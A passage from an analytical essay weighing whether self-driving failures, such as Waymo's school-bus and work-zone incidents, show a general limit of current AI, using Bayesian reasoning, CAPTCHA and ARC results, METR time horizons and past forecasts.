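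Austin's school-bus count has the same problem. Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses "thousands" of times a week, but that figure covers the whole country, so dividing Austin's 24 violations by it would not give the city's violation rate. If the violations took place over 20 school weeks and "thousands" means 3,000, the calculation would give one violation in 2,500 encounters, based on 60,000 encounters nationwide.

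But the 24 violations come from one city, Austin, while the 60,000 encounters come from all of them. Austin accounts for about 7% of Waymo's driverless miles. If it has the same share of the encounters, the violation rate there is about one in 180. An encounter may also include driving past a parked bus with its stop arm folded, when the car doesn't have to stop. If the arm was out in only a tenth of the Austin encounters, the rate becomes one in 18. These two assumptions alone raise the estimate almost 140-fold, and it still leaves out violations that no camera recorded.

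The district could use its bus cameras to measure a violation rate if it logged every vehicle that encounters an extended stop arm, including those that stop, and noted which ones are Waymos. Dividing violations by encounters for each group would show how often the robotaxis break the law at a school bus, and whether Austin's human drivers do so more often.

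## Whether driving failures say anything about general AI

Even an exact count of a robotaxi's violations describes only one kind of machine. Whether the violations are evidence about AI in general depends on how surprising they would be if AI were otherwise doing fine. If today's neural networks can't generalise, meaning they can't cope with situations unlike their training examples, we would expect failures on the road. But cars might fail for other reasons even if the networks can generalise.

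Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Let $F$ be the persistent failures, $L$ the hypothesis that current methods have this limit, and $C$ the hypothesis that they can generalise. Then

$$\frac{P(L \mid F)}{P(C \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid L)}{P(F \mid C)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(C)}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the past decade's self-driving failures had a probability of 0.9 if the limit is real and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is then 1.5, which should raise a person's confidence in the limit from 50% to only 60%.

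The table keeps the 0.9 and varies the other number.

| Chance of the failures if methods can generalise | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% |

Almost everyone would agree that a real limit makes failures likely, so the argument is mostly about the first column. Any other explanation for the failures, such as a small onboard computer or a very strict safety standard, raises the number in that column and makes the failures weaker evidence of a real limit.

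Waymo's cars made 13 recorded entries into work zones in April and May 2026, but the cars shared the same software, so these were far from 13 independent pieces of evidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each entry would count much of the same evidence repeatedly and turn even odds into 195 to 1.

### Crosswalks in a still picture

Many websites ask visitors to prove they are human by clicking on pictures of crosswalks, buses or traffic lights. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, report that their software passed Google's version of this test every time, compared with 68–71% in earlier work. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, passed 92.6% of 500 sessions using free models on an ordinary laptop. Difficulty recognising crosswalks in still pictures is therefore not what keeps current AI from driving safely.

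These tests are more lenient than driving, though, because a visitor who gets one puzzle wrong usually gets another, while a car that has driven past a school bus can't try again. The model that Plesner and colleagues used to classify pictures named the right object only 82.4% of the time, which is less than one nine (90%) of reliability, yet their software still passed every time.

A harder version of the test divides one photograph into 16 squares, and the solver must select every square that contains the object. Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested a general-purpose detector on 338 of these grids and counted an answer as correct only if every square was right. It solved 43.5% of them, but none of the 24 crosswalk grids. They attribute this to crosswalks being flat patterns on the ground. Claude Sonnet 5, a general model from Anthropic, solved 95.5% of the puzzles with separate pictures but only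 50.5% of the grids. Most of its mistakes on grids involved one to three squares at the edge of the object.

Online-mapping models have similar trouble when they find a crosswalk but draw it a metre out of place. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, notes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that when researchers examined failures on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer by looking at its screen, about three quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Current models may share a weakness in placing things precisely. If so, road perception does reveal something about AI in general, but something much narrower than Marcus claims.

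### What fits in a car

The most capable AI models run in data centres, while a car's models have to fit on its own computer and decide within a fraction of a second. *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this puts cars at a severe disadvantage. By its rough estimate, a network ten times as large would have added tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%, and one 100 times as large would be infeasible for at least a decade.

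The range estimate is easy to check. If Tesla's driving computer draws 36 watts, it uses 0.36 kWh in ten hours, or about 0.7% of a 55 kWh battery. Ten times the power would use almost 7% of the battery, and 100 times would use about 65%. This assumes that power rises in proportion to network size, but more efficient chips would change that relationship. A more expensive computer is also easier to justify in a robotaxi than in a private car, because a robotaxi earns money for much of the day.

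A car could send its images to a larger model in a data centre, but it would have to handle lost connections, and large models are slow. Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 38 seconds to sort nine pictures, in which time a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 500 m. Handling the pictures one by one took up much of that time, so a system built for driving would be much faster.

A small network may therefore fail on an unfamiliar scene that a larger one of the same kind would handle correctly. This makes road failures more likely even if current methods can generalise, so those failures are weaker evidence about chatbots and other large models.

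Size doesn't obviously explain the school-bus fault of autumn 2025, when a revised prediction triggered the wrong traffic rule. That fault is also poor evidence of a limit on generalising, since earlier software had handled the same situation. The Oltorf Street error is poor evidence too, because a person gave the wrong answer. The cases most relevant to Marcus's claim are those in which a car misread something unusual, such as the closure signs in Phoenix or the truck being unloaded outside Brooks's house.

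### Cost, regulation and the permitted error rate

Robotaxis might also be scarce because they are expensive to run. The LessWrong author later added figures on Cruise, reportedly from a 2023 *New York Times* article. According to these figures, General Motors was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, each car cost $150,000 to $200,000, and there were 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, who then ran Cruise, replied that this was how often the cars asked for help, but he didn't say how often they received it. Driving without passengers also costs money, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

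Staff costs depend on how well the cars generalise, because a car that generalised better would need fewer people to help it. Some of the other costs are unrelated to generalisation.

Regulation can also delay self-driving cars regardless of how well they drive, as when a regulator postpones a hearing. But California banned driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after they repeatedly entered work zones. The ban covers driverless testing as well as paid rides, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Because driving failures led to the ban, it shouldn't be cited as an outside cause of slow progress.

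The permitted error rate is a better reason to separate driving from other work. The LessWrong author suggests that if cars and people were indestructible and bounced off each other, robotaxis would probably exist already. If a company had to close its chatbot after it insulted more than ten users, no chatbot would have survived. On this view, the two technologies differ more in how much failure the public will accept than in what they can do. Karpathy would reply that some software needs as much care as driving.

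Public data can't show how many years of delay each cause has added, but a shortage of vehicles explains little of it. In 2018, Waymo made deals for up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar and up to 62,000 from Chrysler, but eight years later it had about 4,000 cars in all.

### The fleet and the forecasts

That figure comes from *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 US metropolitan areas. Earlier in 2026, Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides per week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News).

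The table sets this beside what doubters wrote. The first two rows come from the LessWrong author and the others from Bouchard.

| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2023: perhaps 500 driverless cars exist, with limited hours and areas | Waymo alone has about 4,000, still in limited areas |
| 2023: robotaxis will have arrived at a million rides a day with nobody ready to take over | About 71,000 a day at Waymo, with remote assistance |
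| 2023: no car can drive wherever and whenever a typical person can | Still true |
| 2025: Waymo has only about 2,000 cars | The fleet doubled in about 14 months |
| 2025: Waymo will probably close before it deploys 82,000 cars | Undecided; it has about 5% of that number |

The doubters were right that driving everywhere would remain unsolved, but Waymo's service has grown faster than their tone suggested. At 500,000 rides a week, 4,000 cars make about 18 rides each per day. Stumpf cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Reaching the first target would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. At the current rate per car, 20,000 cars would make about 360,000 rides a day, and a million rides a day would take about 56,000 cars.

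People have been misled before by extrapolating growth in self-driving. In 2023, a reader of the LessWrong post extrapolated Cruise's mileage growth to almost a trillion total miles by the end of 2027, and the post's author briefly concluded that a million rides a day might come in 2025. But General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

Expansion is evidence too, and someone who updates on the failures should also update on the new cities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that service in 15 areas by late 2026 had a probability of 0.4 if current methods can't generalise and 0.7 if they can. That ratio is 0.57. Multiplied by the 1.5 for the failures, it gives 0.86, and even odds end at 46%, slightly below where they started. (Multiplying treats the two facts as independent under each hypothesis, which is only roughly true.)

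In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He gave this outcome a 60% chance at first and less than 50% by 2018. He lost, since the first service that might have counted didn't open until 2022, in Phoenix.

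In July 2023, Christiano thought he should have said 30–40%, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. His new median forecast for service in ten of the 50 largest US cities was two and a half years away, or about January 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought Waymo to 14 cities at the start of September 2026. At least ten of the 14 are among the 50 largest, so that milestone came at most eight months after his median and about three years after the deadline of the bets he lost. He allowed an extra year for the service to cover more than half of each city's commutes, but a list of cities can't show whether that has happened.

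Losing changed his view of AI only a little, so in effect he judged the likelihood ratio to be close to 1. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much wider than benchmark scores suggest, and he trusts sceptical forecasts somewhat more. But he didn't think this one example showed that reliability will hold back AI everywhere, because driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, whereas a programmer can run tests and check the work before anyone uses it. He still gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts.

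He also had a reason to treat the two forecasts differently. The people he knew who worked on self-driving cars had thought him far too optimistic, while the AI researchers he respects most thought his 30% was too low. Researchers can be wrong about their own field, though, and many have a stake in its success.

### Thirty hours at the wheel

A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver and still make mistakes around work zones. Some people conclude from this that the brain learns in a way that current AI lacks, and that the missing method would matter far beyond driving.

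The usual reply is that those 50 hours of driving practice follow almost two decades of learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. Someone who has been awake for 16 hours a day for 16 years has about 93,000 hours of experience, so 50 more would add only about 0.05%.

This explains why the lessons can be short, but the cars still have far more experience. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 220 million miles take 11 million hours, nearly 120 times as long as the teenager has been awake. The comparison is unfair to the cars in some ways. Many of their miles repeat the same streets, Waymo may train on only a fraction of them, and its cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver does. The teenager's brain is also a far larger network than any car carries, and evolution shaped its structure for moving through the world.

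One defender of the reply estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing learning system would match a human driver after about two years of varied driving experience. That system would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. The defender also concedes that AI research still lacks some ideas, especially for learning continuously from new experience. Nobody has built such a system, so the estimate helps clarify the disagreement but does little to resolve it.

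Huang and colleagues' full collection of rare scenes is about 111 hours long, and training on part of it raised a small general model's score on driving decisions by almost 30 points. That is a large gain from about as much practice as a learner driver gets, so it is some evidence that broad learning reduces the driving practice needed. However, the clips came with written explanations, and nobody measured how many of the decisions a learner driver would get right.

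### Fast progress elsewhere

METR usually rates an AI system by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For driving, it used Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a person has to supervise, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements come at a constant average rate, with a mean time $M$ between them, the chance of driving for a time $t$ without one is $e^{-t/M}$. This falls to one half at

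$$t = M \ln 2 \approx 0.69M$$

The horizon for Tesla's software doubled about every 20 months, while the horizon for programming, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. Over five years, doubling every 20 months multiplies the horizon by eight, while doubling every four months multiplies it by about 33,000. Even the slower long-run trend for software tasks, one doubling every 196 days (METR, 2026), is about three times as fast as the trend for driving. At Tesla's pace, a tenfold improvement in reliability, or one more nine, would take about five and a half years.

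The driving data is weak. It comes from a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with two tracking apps, and owners may switch the software on only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but found no suitable Waymo data, so the slow trend may reflect Tesla more than driving in general. There was still some progress. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which would be unlikely if driving had already reached a fixed limit.

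A 50% horizon also hides how much reliability matters. A car that needs help once an hour on average has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes, but the stretch it can complete 99.9% of the time lasts 3.6 seconds. A software agent with an impressive 50% horizon could look just as bad by the standard people apply to cars.

How hard tasks are for people is a poor guide to which ones AI will master first. METR calls AI abilities "jagged" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the best systems at the time completed little more than 40% of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld. People take about two minutes on these tasks and get them right 73% of the time. Yet AI could already quickly find information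 in texts that would take most people days to read.

AI scores on abstract puzzles have risen quickly. In 2024, Plesner and colleagues suggested replacing pictures of crosswalks with a set of visual puzzles called ARC, because people could solve 80% of them and the best programs only 31%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, and the best score was 0.5% when it came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the same model solved 97.6% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level math questions.

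These results count against Marcus's argument. Models that learn from examples now solve many puzzles designed to be unlike their training data, so a car's failure in an odd scene can't simply be blamed on learning from examples. He could answer that streets lack the clean rules and clear goals of puzzles. That may be right, but it is a narrower claim about the physical world, which makes the premise linking cars to chatbots harder to defend.

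They also weaken Brooks and Bouchard's expectation that AI should master driving well before more intellectual work. Perceiving the world and reacting to it quickly may only seem easy because people evolved to do it well. Christiano thinks driving could be as hard for AI as engineering or science. They don't weaken Brooks's other premise, because if a system can't drive where people can, it still lacks an ability he counts as part of human-level intelligence.

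Vance's reading fits the uneven record best. A model that solves 62.7% of unfamiliar puzzles is impressively general but falls short of one nine of reliability (90%). The puzzle results don't affect Koopman's argument much, because even a clever car would need a safe way to respond to what it didn't understand.

### Testing a driver without the car's limits

Researchers could remove most of the competing explanations by testing a frontier model in a simulator that pauses while the model computes each action, so that its size and speed no longer matter. They would build several thousand rare scenes and keep them unpublished so that no model could have trained on them. The frontier model, a network small enough for a car and a group of licensed drivers would each drive through the same scenes using the same simulated images. The human results would also expose scenes that were unrealistic or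 had no safe solution.

If the frontier model did far worse than the people even with unlimited time, a small computer could not explain the failure. Such a failure might have a probability of only 0.1 if current methods can generalise, so it would raise the probability that they can't from 50% to 90%, as in the first row of the opening table. If the frontier model did as well as the people and the small network did badly, the limit would be how much computing power fits in a car. If the frontier model usually drove well but made a serious mistake in one scene out of 200 where people made none, the problem would be reliability.

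Waymo could provide evidence from real streets by publishing how often per mile its cars asked for help during their first months in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, along with the rate in Phoenix over the same period. Similar rates would suggest that what the cars have learned carries over to new cities. A much higher rate in the new cities, on roads of similar difficulty, would mean the cars still have to learn each city largely from scratch.
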